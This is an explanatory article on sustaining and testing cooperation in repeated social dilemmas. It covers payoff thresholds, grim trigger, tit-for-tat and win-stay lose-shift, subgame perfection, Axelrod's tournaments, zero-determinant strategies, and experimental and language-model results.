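# Sustaining cooperation in repeated social dilemmas and testing whether it is robust

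## Repeated social dilemmas, strategies and states

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by defecting, or is at least tempted to defect, but all of them are better off if everyone cooperates. The dilemma is repeated when the same participants face it many times and can react to earlier rounds. Two firms that set prices every week face a repeated dilemma, as do rival states that set military budgets every year. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the best-known social dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later named it the prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated, although defection is the better choice in any single round.

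Many participants in repeated social dilemmas are now programs. Firms let software set prices. Researchers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and they also have language models play the same games. People who build or evaluate these agents usually work from a record of past play. Even if that record shows cooperation, it is hard to tell whether the cooperation will continue after a mistake or with a new partner.

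### One round of the game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Studies of repeated play, such as *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024), usually add the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round.

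The donation game is a simple special case. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, as in *From extortion to generosity* (2013). With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 | S = −1 |
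| Player defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Both conditions hold, since 3 > 2 > 0 > −1 and 4 > 2. Taking turns defecting would give each player an average of 1 per round, half of what steady cooperation gives.

In either column, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, because the defector avoids the cost and the partner's gift does not depend on what the defector does. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and two players who both follow this reasoning get 0 each when they could have had 2. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry. Language models mostly defect too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in several one-round dilemmas, and the newer models nearly always defected.

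In the donation game, every cooperative act adds b − c = 2 to the pair's joint payoff, whichever player performs it. A pair's cooperation rate therefore equals the share of the highest possible joint payoff that it earns, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses this to calculate one from the other.

### Repetition, discounting and the last round

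In a repeated game a partner can answer a defection in later rounds, so a player has to compare whole streams of payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, steady cooperation in the donation game is worth

2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.9)² + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20,

and steady mutual defection is worth 0. A player who takes 3 today and thereby loses all later cooperation gets 3 instead of 20. At a low enough δ the comparison turns the other way.

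One can also read δ as the probability that another round will follow, with almost no change to the mathematics. At δ = 0.9, the game then lasts ten rounds on average. Reinforcement learning papers use γ for the same quantity. Some, including *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), also multiply the total by 1 − γ, which turns the 20 back into 2 per round.

A known last round can prevent cooperation. Suppose both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so each defects there, as in a single-round game. In round nine, both know that the other will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so cooperating earns nothing later and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. It also works when the players know only a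 maximum number of rounds, provided each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

People in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the end is open, except in the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One weakness of the backward-induction argument for defecting in every round is its assumption that a player who has just watched a long run of cooperation, which rational players should never have begun, still expects the partner to be rational in the next round. Slight doubt about the partner's rationality can make cooperating worthwhile. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models from 2024 and 2025 that they would play exactly ten rounds. Four of the five cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

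Relying on such restraint is risky, because defecting in the final round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Experimenters therefore usually avoid a known final round. To avoid the noise that random stopping adds to results, Tewolde and colleagues used 15 rounds and weighted each round's payoff by the chance of reaching it, with a continuation probability (δ) of 0.8. Those 15 rounds carry more than 96 per cent of the total weight. At δ = 0.9, it takes 44 rounds to cover 99 per cent.

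### Larger groups and shared resources

The public goods game extends the dilemma to many players. Each of k players decides whether to pay a cost c into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all k players, including those who paid nothing. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, require that 1 < r < k. Each unit paid in then brings the group r units but returns only r/k, less than one unit, to the player who paid. With three players and r = 1.5, a player gets back half of their own contribution.

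When people share a resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, their actions today also affect what they can gain tomorrow. Geng and colleagues model this as a donation game in which the benefit is high while the resource is productive and lower when it is degraded. If both players cooperate, the resource stays productive or recovers, but if either defects, it is degraded in the next round.

### Strategies and states

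A strategy gives an action, or a probability of cooperating, for every state in which the player might have to choose, including states that play never reaches. A state is the information the strategy uses to choose. In the most general case, it is the entire history of play. Each round adds one of four possible pairs of actions to that history, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds, and nobody writes out such a strategy in full.

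Memory-one strategies keep only the last round. A rule of this kind consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and one more for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD. The player's own action comes first, so a player who cooperated while the partner defected is in state CD, and the partner is in state DC. In five much-studied rules all the probabilities are 0 or 1:

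| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

In the textbook version of grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If grim-trigger players remembered only one round, two of them would start cooperating again if both cooperated by accident in the same round. A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's last action. A win-stay lose-shift player repeats its last action if that action earned 3 or 2 and changes it if it earned 0 or −1.

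In the shared-resource game of Geng and colleagues, players see only whether the resource is productive or degraded, so there are two states and a strategy has two entries. One strategy is to cooperate in both states. Another is to cooperate while the resource is productive and defect once it has degraded.

### Equilibrium, on the path and off it

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a different strategy while the others keep theirs. Always cooperating is not an equilibrium for two players, because either could switch to always defecting and earn 3 per round, which is worth 30 at δ = 0.9 instead of 20. Always defecting is an equilibrium, because a player who cooperated alone would only lose by it. Grim trigger is also an equilibrium at δ = 0.9 when both players use it, because a player who defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. The same repeated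 game thus has one equilibrium with full cooperation and another with none, and repetition alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

On-path states are those that occur when all players follow their strategies. Off-path states occur only through a mistake or a deviation. For two grim-trigger players, CC is on the path, and CD, DC and DD are off it.

A Nash equilibrium can include strategies that prescribe bad choices off the path of play, in situations that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a player who always defects, except that it would cooperate if the partner had cooperated at, say, the fifteenth opportunity. Against a partner who always defects, the exception never applies. Both players get 0 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But the exception is a bad rule, because if it did apply,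 the player would lose 1 by cooperating with someone who is going to defect anyway.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, excludes such rules. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every state onward, including states that play would never reach. Two grim-trigger players meet this requirement at δ = 0.9. After a defection, each expects the other to defect forever, so cooperating would only lower a player's own payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any game in which some outcome is better for everyone than a one-round equilibrium, provided δ is high enough.

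### One record, several rules

A pair of grim-trigger players and a pair who always cooperate produce the same record if both pairs start by cooperating and nobody makes a mistake. Every round is CC, and every player's total is 20. A longer record would not distinguish the pairs, because both visit only CC, where the two rules prescribe the same action. The rules prescribe opposite actions in each of the other three states.

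The difference appears as soon as something disturbs the play. If an experimenter forces one player to defect for one round, players who always cooperate return to CC in the next round, while grim-trigger players defect from then on. If a habitual defector instead replaces one player, the remaining grim-trigger player loses 1 in the first round and then stops giving, whereas a player who always cooperates loses 1 every round.

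Other rules fit too. Any memory-one player who cooperates at the start and after CC produces the same record against a partner of the same kind. Its responses after CD, DC and DD can be anything, so eight deterministic rules fit. They include tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, and the rule of repeating one's own last action. Two players who follow that last rule cooperate forever from a cooperative start, though neither responds to the other. If one of them defects by mistake, it keeps defecting while its partner keeps cooperating and being exploited.

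When Pal and colleagues told five language models that a game would last at least ten rounds, every pairing cooperated in every round. They had also asked each model, fifty times per outcome, what it would do after each possible result of the previous round. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated all fifty times and GPT-4o never did. The ten rounds of play did not reveal this difference because mutual defection never occurred. The elicited rules may not be exactly the ones the models followed in play, since the prompts used to elicit them showed only one past round, while the games showed the whole history.

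The shared resource hides differences between strategies in the same way. Players who cooperate only while the resource is productive will keep a productive resource productive, just as unconditional cooperators do. If the resource starts out degraded, unconditional cooperators restore it in one round, while the conditional cooperators never do.

A state-specific shortcut is cooperation that appears only because play starts from, or stays in, particular states, with no rule that would sustain it elsewhere. For example, two players who each repeat their own last action keep cooperating only if both are already cooperating. Grim trigger is a borderline case. Its threat of defection deters a selfish partner, but a grim-trigger pair cooperates from only one of the four states and cannot return to cooperation from the other three. Players who always cooperate do so in every state, but they depend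 on having a partner who will not exploit them. Geng and colleagues show that learning agents can also settle into cooperation that lasts only because they explore too little.

### The order of work

The designer first checks the payoffs and the discount factor. If a lone defector comes out ahead even under the harshest punishment a partner can impose, no amount of training will sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. If cooperation can be worthwhile, the designer chooses a way to make it depend on the partner's past behaviour and to restore it after mistakes. Where several patterns of cooperation are possible, the agents also need a shared convention about which one to follow. The designer then trains the agents and needs to monitor which states they visit while they learn.

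To test whether cooperation is robust, the tester first freezes the policies by switching off learning and exploration, then starts them from every state in turn. Forcing deviations shows whether cooperation returns and whether defecting would have raised the defecting agent's payoff. The tester then pairs each agent with partners from other training runs. The same checks are useful when cooperation is unwanted, such as when a competition authority suspects two pricing algorithms of jointly keeping prices high.

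## Checking that cooperation can pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment for a defector is for the partner to defect in every later round, because the defector can always get at least P by defecting too. Grim trigger uses this punishment, so its threshold shows whether any rule could sustain cooperation.

Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who cooperates gets R in every round, and a player who defects gets T once and P from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

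R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the donation game the right-hand side is c/b, so the threshold in the running example is 1/3. At δ = 0.3, steady cooperation yields 2.86 in total, less than the 3 from a single defection. Taking turns does not help, because the player whose turn it is to give gives up 1 now to receive 3 in the next round, which is worthwhile only if 3δ ≥ 1, the same threshold.

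The same comparison works for a group whose members all stop contributing after any defection. In the public goods game the threshold is (k − r)/(r(k − 1)). With r = 1.5, it rises from 1/2 for three players to 0.63 for ten. Missing information also raises the threshold. Geng and colleagues find that when players change partners and refuse to help those with a bad reputation, δq must exceed c/b, where q is the chance of seeing the partner's reputation. At δ = 0.9, q must exceed 0.37.

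### What the folk theorem allows

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible, but so are many other outcomes. Game theorists knew in the 1950s that patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs in equilibrium. They called this result the folk theorem because nobody had published it.

In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a version with subgame-perfect equilibria, which extends grim trigger to other games. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some one-round equilibrium does, by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after anyone deviates.

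Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to outcomes that give each player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as it can. Holding a defector to this payoff can hurt the punisher more than the defector, so the punisher needs a reason to go through with it. With two players, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original pattern, and any departure during the punishment restarts it. With three or more, the players afterwards reward those who punished, which is impossible if everyone's payoffs always rise and fall together. In one three-player game of this kind, two players can hold the third to 0 in a single round, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

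In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff and the one-round equilibrium payoff are both P, so Friedman's simpler punishment covers the same outcomes.

The trouble for a designer is that the theorem permits many patterns of play and does not determine which one players will follow. In the donation game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above 0. They could cooperate in every round, or in one round out of ten. They could also settle into an exploitative pattern in which one player defects every second round, the other always cooperates, and each threatens to defect forever if the other breaks the pattern. The first then averages about 2.5 per round and the second about 0.5. At δ = 0.9 the exploited player still has reason to comply. Even at the start of a round in which it will lose 1, continuing the pattern is worth a discounted total of 4.2 to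 it, and refusing is worth 0.

### Checking one deviation at a time

Once the designer has a particular rule in mind, the question is whether it is subgame-perfect. A player could deviate in endlessly many ways, but the one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to try them all. The procedure is to take each state in turn and compare two totals, with the partner keeping to its own rule throughout:

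- the payoff from following the rule from now on
- the payoff from doing the opposite once and following the rule afterwards

The strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if neither player can ever gain by deviating once and then returning to their strategy. When both players use the same deterministic memory-one rule, checking this takes four comparisons.

Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, proves the principle in two steps. First, if a series of deviations raises a player's payoff, a finite series does too, because distant rounds carry so little weight that the player could return to the rule after some late round and keep at least part of the gain. Second, if the last deviation in the finite series is profitable by itself, it is the profitable single deviation. Otherwise, the player can drop it without loss and check the one before. Since the whole series is profitable,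 this search must end at a single profitable deviation.

The first step depends on discounting. LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games* give an example without discounting. A person chooses a or b in every round and gets 1 in total if she chooses a infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. If she always chooses b, she gets 0, and switching to a in a single round doesn't change that, although always choosing a would give her 1.

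Checking only the states that normally occur is not enough, even to establish a Nash equilibrium. An exercise of Ali's has two tit-for-tat players with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1. If δ is 0.3, a player who defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat gets 4 and −1 alternately, a discounted average of 2.85, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. A player who defects forever averages 3.1. The single deviation pays less than cooperating only because returning to tit-for-tat afterwards is itself a mistake, and only a check of the off-path states reveals that.

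The procedure also detects small differences in how a programmer writes a rule. The LSE notes distinguish a grim trigger that reacts only to the partner's defections from one that reacts to either player's. Suppose a player using the first version defects by mistake in round five. Its partner has cooperated so far, so the rule prescribes cooperation in round six, even though the partner will now defect. Cooperating would give the player a payoff 1 lower than defecting, so this version is not subgame-perfect. The second version is subgame-perfect, as is the one-round version of grim trigger in the running example.

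The table below compares the totals for three rules at δ = 0.9. The first number in each cell is the total from following the rule, and the second is the total from deviating once.

| Last round (own action first) | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 20 / 3 | 20 / 19.2 | 20 / 11.05 |
| CD | 0 / −1 | 18 / 15.2 | 11.05 / 20 |
| DC | 0 / −1 | 18 / 15.2 | 8.95 / 0 |
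| DD | 0 / −1 | 20 / 19.2 | 0 / 8.95 |

Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift pass in every state. Tit-for-tat fails after CD and after DD.

### The threshold for win-stay lose-shift

A player who defects against a win-stay lose-shift partner gets T. Both players then defect, which gives P, and after that both cooperate again. The deviation changes only two rounds, so it does not pay when

R + δR ≥ T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

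In the donation game this threshold is c/(b − c), or 1/2 in the running example. The comparison is the same after DD, since the rule prescribes cooperation there too. After CD or DC the partner is about to defect, so a player who cooperated would lose 1 immediately and delay the return to cooperation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) obtain the same threshold for agents that learn by playing against copies of themselves and explore little.

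A defector loses little if cooperation resumes after one round of punishment. At δ = 0.9, it loses 0.8 out of 20, compared with 17 under grim trigger.

In some games, one round of punishment is too weak to deter defection at any discount factor below 1. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments used the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which the formula gives (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A defector gains 2 in one round and loses 2 in the next, but the later loss is discounted, so defecting is still worthwhile. Win-stay lose-shift therefore fails at every δ below 1, although grim trigger works from 1/2 upwards. With two rounds of mutual defection before the return to cooperation, the condition becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds from about δ = 0.62, but players then have to remember more than the last round. A designer who uses a rule in a new game has to recalculate its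 threshold.

Geng and colleagues derive a similar pair of thresholds for the shared resource. The benefit is b₁ while the resource is productive and b₂ once it has degraded. Players who cooperate only while the resource is productive need δ > c/b₁, as with grim trigger. If players cooperate in both states, a defector saves c now and loses b₁ − b₂ once, so cooperation requires δ > c/(b₁ − b₂). With c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5, the thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. If b₂ is 2 instead, the second threshold rises to 1, and the loss from degrading the resource is too small to deter defection.

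### Why tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect

Two tit-for-tat players at δ = 0.9 have no reason to leave CC. A player who defects once gets 3. In the next round it copies its partner's earlier cooperation while the partner copies its defection, so it gets −1. The two go on trading places, and the player who defected first earns

3 − 0.9 + 3(0.9)² − (0.9)³ + … = (3 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 11.05,

against 20 for cooperating throughout. Other deviations fall short of 20 as well. Defecting forever earns 3 in total, and defecting once and then cooperating through the partner's retaliation earns 3 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 18.3. Tit-for-tat against itself is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

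When one player cooperates and its partner defects, the partner will cooperate next, because it copies the exploited player's last move. If the exploited player retaliates, as the rule requires, its payoffs alternate between 3 and −1, starting with 3, for a total of 11.05. If it cooperates instead, both players return to CC immediately and it earns 20. Forgiving earns nearly twice as much, so the exploited player would rather not carry out the threat that keeps the players in CC.

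The rule also fails after DD. If both players follow it, they get 0 forever. A player who instead cooperates once loses 1 in that round, gains 3 in the next, and keeps alternating between these payoffs, for a total of 8.95.

If δ is left open, the comparisons after CC and DC require δ to be at least 1/3, and those after CD and DD require it to be at most 1/3. So tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect in this game only at δ = 1/3, which Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* calls an "unrealistic knife-edge condition". That value exists only because T + S = R + P in the donation game. With the payoffs in Ali's exercise, the comparison after CC requires δ to be at least 1/4 and the one after CD at most 1/4, while the one after DC requires at least 2/3 and the one after DD at most 2/3, so no δ satisfies all four.

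Learning agents face a related difficulty. Geng and colleagues point out that a patient agent playing against tit-for-tat has good reason to switch to always cooperating. Once it switches, it no longer deters defection.

### The risk of cooperating first

The thresholds so far assume that each player knows which rule the other follows. With a new partner, a player may have to cooperate before it knows whether the partner will. One way to measure the risk is to suppose that the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects.

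A grim-trigger player then expects p(b − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)c, because it loses c once if the partner turns out to be a defector. A player who always defects expects pb. Grim trigger is the better choice when

p ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

At δ = 0.9 this critical belief is 1/18, or about 0.056, so cooperation is worth trying even if only one partner in eighteen reciprocates. At δ = 0.5 it is 0.5. At δ = 1/3, the lowest δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium, it is 1, so any doubt about the partner makes defecting better.

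Unlike the equilibrium threshold, the critical belief depends on the sucker's payoff, S. If S fell from −1 to −8 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold for grim trigger would still be 1/3, but at δ = 0.9 the critical belief would rise from 0.056 to 0.32.

Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when the critical belief is at most one half, which means that grim trigger is a best reply to a partner equally likely to use either strategy. In the donation game this requires δ ≥ 2c/(b + c), which is 1/2 in the running example. This value equals the threshold for win-stay lose-shift only because b is three times c in the example.

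### What people do in the laboratory

The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers. The experiments covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in them. Each person played several repeated games, so the survey could separate beginners from experienced players. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round.

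| Repeated game | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Not risk-dominant | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| 7th | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| 15th | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

The equilibrium threshold is a good predictor of where cooperation will fail. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience wherever no equilibrium supported it. Where an equilibrium did support it, experienced players still cooperated only about half the time. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games.

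Cooperation can also be low when it is risk-dominant, and the size of the critical belief matters more than whether it falls below one half. Two of the experiments had δ = 0.875, far above the equilibrium threshold for each. In one, the critical belief was about 0.05, and 86 per cent of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In the other, a much worse sucker's payoff raised the critical belief to 0.35, and only about a third cooperated. Among games where cooperation was risk-dominant, cooperation by the fifteenth game was about 11 percentage points lower for each increase of 0.1 in the critical belief. Where cooperation was not risk-dominant, the critical belief had no clear effect.

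The survey also fits a regression to payoffs that match those in the running example after rescaling. At δ = 0.895, predicted first-round cooperation rises from 62 per cent in the first game to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. At δ = 0.5 it stays close to 50 per cent, and at δ = 0.105 it falls from 49 to 20 per cent.

People seem to revise their beliefs from game to game. Someone whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, usually against a different person. If early beliefs lie near the critical value, a few encounters may therefore determine whether a group learns to cooperate or to defect. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold also predicts cooperation, and across these experiments it is too closely correlated with the critical belief to tell which is the better measure.

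*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) simulated pairs of Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state. Their cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of people in similar games. Schaefer argues that the critical belief is incomplete because it marks the point where a player should switch from defecting to cooperating but does not measure how strongly the payoffs push a learner away from that point on either side. A ratio of those two forces predicted where cooperation began to appear among the programs and was also a good indicator for people.

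## Making cooperation depend on the partner's past behaviour

If the payoffs allow cooperation, the designer still has to choose a rule for when to cooperate. In direct reciprocity, a player decides whether to cooperate based on what the same partner did earlier. The main choice is how strongly to respond to a defection.

One simple strategy is to always cooperate after the partner has cooperated, and to cooperate with probability q after the partner has defected. This is tit-for-tat when q = 0 and unconditional cooperation when q = 1. A partner who defects once saves c now but lowers its chance of receiving b in the next round by 1 − q. The partner gains nothing by defecting if δ(1 − q)b ≥ c, so in the running example q can be at most 0.63. If q is higher, the partner does best by always defecting.

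*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives a similar condition for players who remember the partner's last n actions. The probability of cooperating must fall by c/(nb) for each defection in memory, which is one sixth when n = 2 and c/b = 1/3. Each defection stays in memory for n rounds, so the total punishment is still c/b.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod looked for a good rule by letting programs compete. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit entries, and 14 did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The programs' total points determined the ranking. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per game, compared with 600 for steady mutual cooperation. The eight entries that never defected first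 took the top eight places.

For the second tournament, Axelrod told entrants what had happened in the first and also invited the public to enter. The field grew to 63 programs, and entrants no longer knew how long a game would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to its simplicity, its combination of retaliation and forgiveness, and the fact that it never defected first and was not designed to outscore its partner. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore a partner, so it won none of its pairings in the first tournament and would have come last if Axelrod had ranked programs by pairings won.

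The ranking also depended on who else had entered. The programs that never defected first scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended mostly on their games against two other entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, tit-for-tat scored 597 and the seventh-placed program 207. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) applied the original scores to a different tournament format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, and the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When they matched only the eight programs that never defected first, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

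Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the tournament's surviving code running again and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the replays and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner. The average cooperation rate was also unusually high, at 75 per cent, because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with rules like tit-for-tat.

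When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries, in 16th place. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it tries to break out of mutual retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem to act at random. Researchers had trained eleven of the top 16 strategies rather than writing them by hand. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of settings.

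A designer who doesn't know who the future partners will be therefore can't rely on a tournament result. Results that hold against every possible partner are more useful.

### Zero-determinant strategies

Some guarantees of this kind follow from simple bookkeeping. Let p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD be a memory-one player's probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, with its own action first. Let v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD be the long-run shares of rounds with those outcomes. In a long game, the player switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so

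(1 − p_CC)v_CC + (1 − p_CD)v_CD = p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD.

The partner's behaviour affects the shares, but the equation holds whatever the partner does and however much it remembers. A player who picks the right four probabilities can turn the equation into one about payoffs.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that a player can enforce a linear relation αs + βs′ + γ = 0 between its own long-run average payoff s and the partner's average s′. They found the strategies that do this by setting a determinant to zero, and named them zero-determinant strategies.

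Suppose a player in the running example cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.5 after CD, 0.3 after DC and 0 after DD. The equation becomes

0.2v_CC + 0.5v_CD = 0.3v_DC.

The payoffs are s = 2v_CC − v_CD + 3v_DC and s′ = 2v_CC + 3v_CD − v_DC. Subtracting three times the second from the first gives

s − 3s′ = −4v_CC − 10v_CD + 6v_DC,

which is zero by the equation above. The player therefore always averages three times as much as its partner. A partner who always defects gets 0. A partner who always cooperates gets 0.8, the most it can get, while the player gets 2.4. Press and Dyson call such a rule extortionate, because the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's even more. In their own example, with Axelrod's payoffs, the extortioner averages 3.73 and a fully cooperative partner 1.91. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the first gain is again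 three times the second.

With other probabilities, a player can fix the partner's average payoff anywhere between P and R, but not its own. In the running example, a player who always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/3 after the partner defects, fixes the partner's average payoff at exactly 2, so the partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This probability of 2/3 is the limit of leniency from the start of the section when there is no discounting.

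Extortion works only if the partner gives in. A learner trained only to maximise its own payoff tends to give in, which makes extortion a concern in training. A tit-for-tat player does not give in, and both players then average 0, because that is the only way the two averages can be equal, as tit-for-tat requires, while one is three times the other, as the extortioner's rule requires. Two extortioners also end up with 0. *The Art of War* cites work by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can be effective if players can identify their opponents and adjust.

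Extortionate strategies can exploit people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. In long games where people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives.

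### Akin's conditions for full cooperation

A designer who wants full cooperation needs a rule that makes exploiting it unprofitable for any partner. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which memory-one rules achieve this when players care about long-run averages. The player must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, so p_CC = 1, and the other probabilities must satisfy

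p_DC(T − R)/(R − S) < 1 − p_CD and p_DD(T − R)/(R − P) < 1 − p_CD.

In the running example, these conditions become p_DC < 3(1 − p_CD) and p_DD < 2(1 − p_CD). Compared with steady cooperation, the partner gains 1 in each round in which it exploits the player, loses 3 in each round in which the player exploits it, and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. With p_CC = 1, the bookkeeping equation links the number of rounds in which the partner exploits the player to the number in which the player defects. The two conditions then ensure that the partner's losses outweigh its gains.

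If both conditions hold, a partner who sometimes defects after mutual cooperation averages less than R. If either fails, at least one of two simple partners can average R or more while keeping the player's average below R. One of these partners always defects, and the other defects only after mutual cooperation.

Testing only against a permanent defector would miss some weak rules. Suppose a player cooperates after CC and DC, cooperates with probability 0.8 after CD, and defects after DD. This rule passes the test because a permanent defector eventually gets stuck in mutual defection and averages 0. But a partner who defects only after mutual cooperation can exploit it, averaging 2.18 while the player gets 0.73.

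Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all meet Akin's conditions in the running example. With Axelrod's payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is a borderline case, because a permanent defector averages 3 against it, the same as from mutual cooperation, while win-stay lose-shift averages 0.5. Akin's conditions concern long-run averages, so a rule such as tit-for-tat can meet them without being subgame-perfect.

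### Partners and rivals

In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) distinguish two kinds of guarantee. With a partner strategy, both players can share the full benefit of cooperation, but a co-player who tries to get an unfair share ends up with less than they would by cooperating. With a competitive strategy, which later work calls a rival strategy, a player never gets less than the co-player. The table applies these definitions to long-run average payoffs in the running example when players make no mistakes.

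| Rule | Co-player's highest possible average | User's average in that case | Partner strategy | Rival strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | No | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Extortion by a factor of three | 0.8 | 2.4 | No | Yes |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

A partner strategy does not protect its user from losses. Against a permanent defector, a win-stay lose-shift player averages −0.5. The defector averages 1.5, less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating. But a badly trained or malicious co-player may defect anyway. Rival strategies prevent that kind of loss, but most of them give up cooperation to do so.

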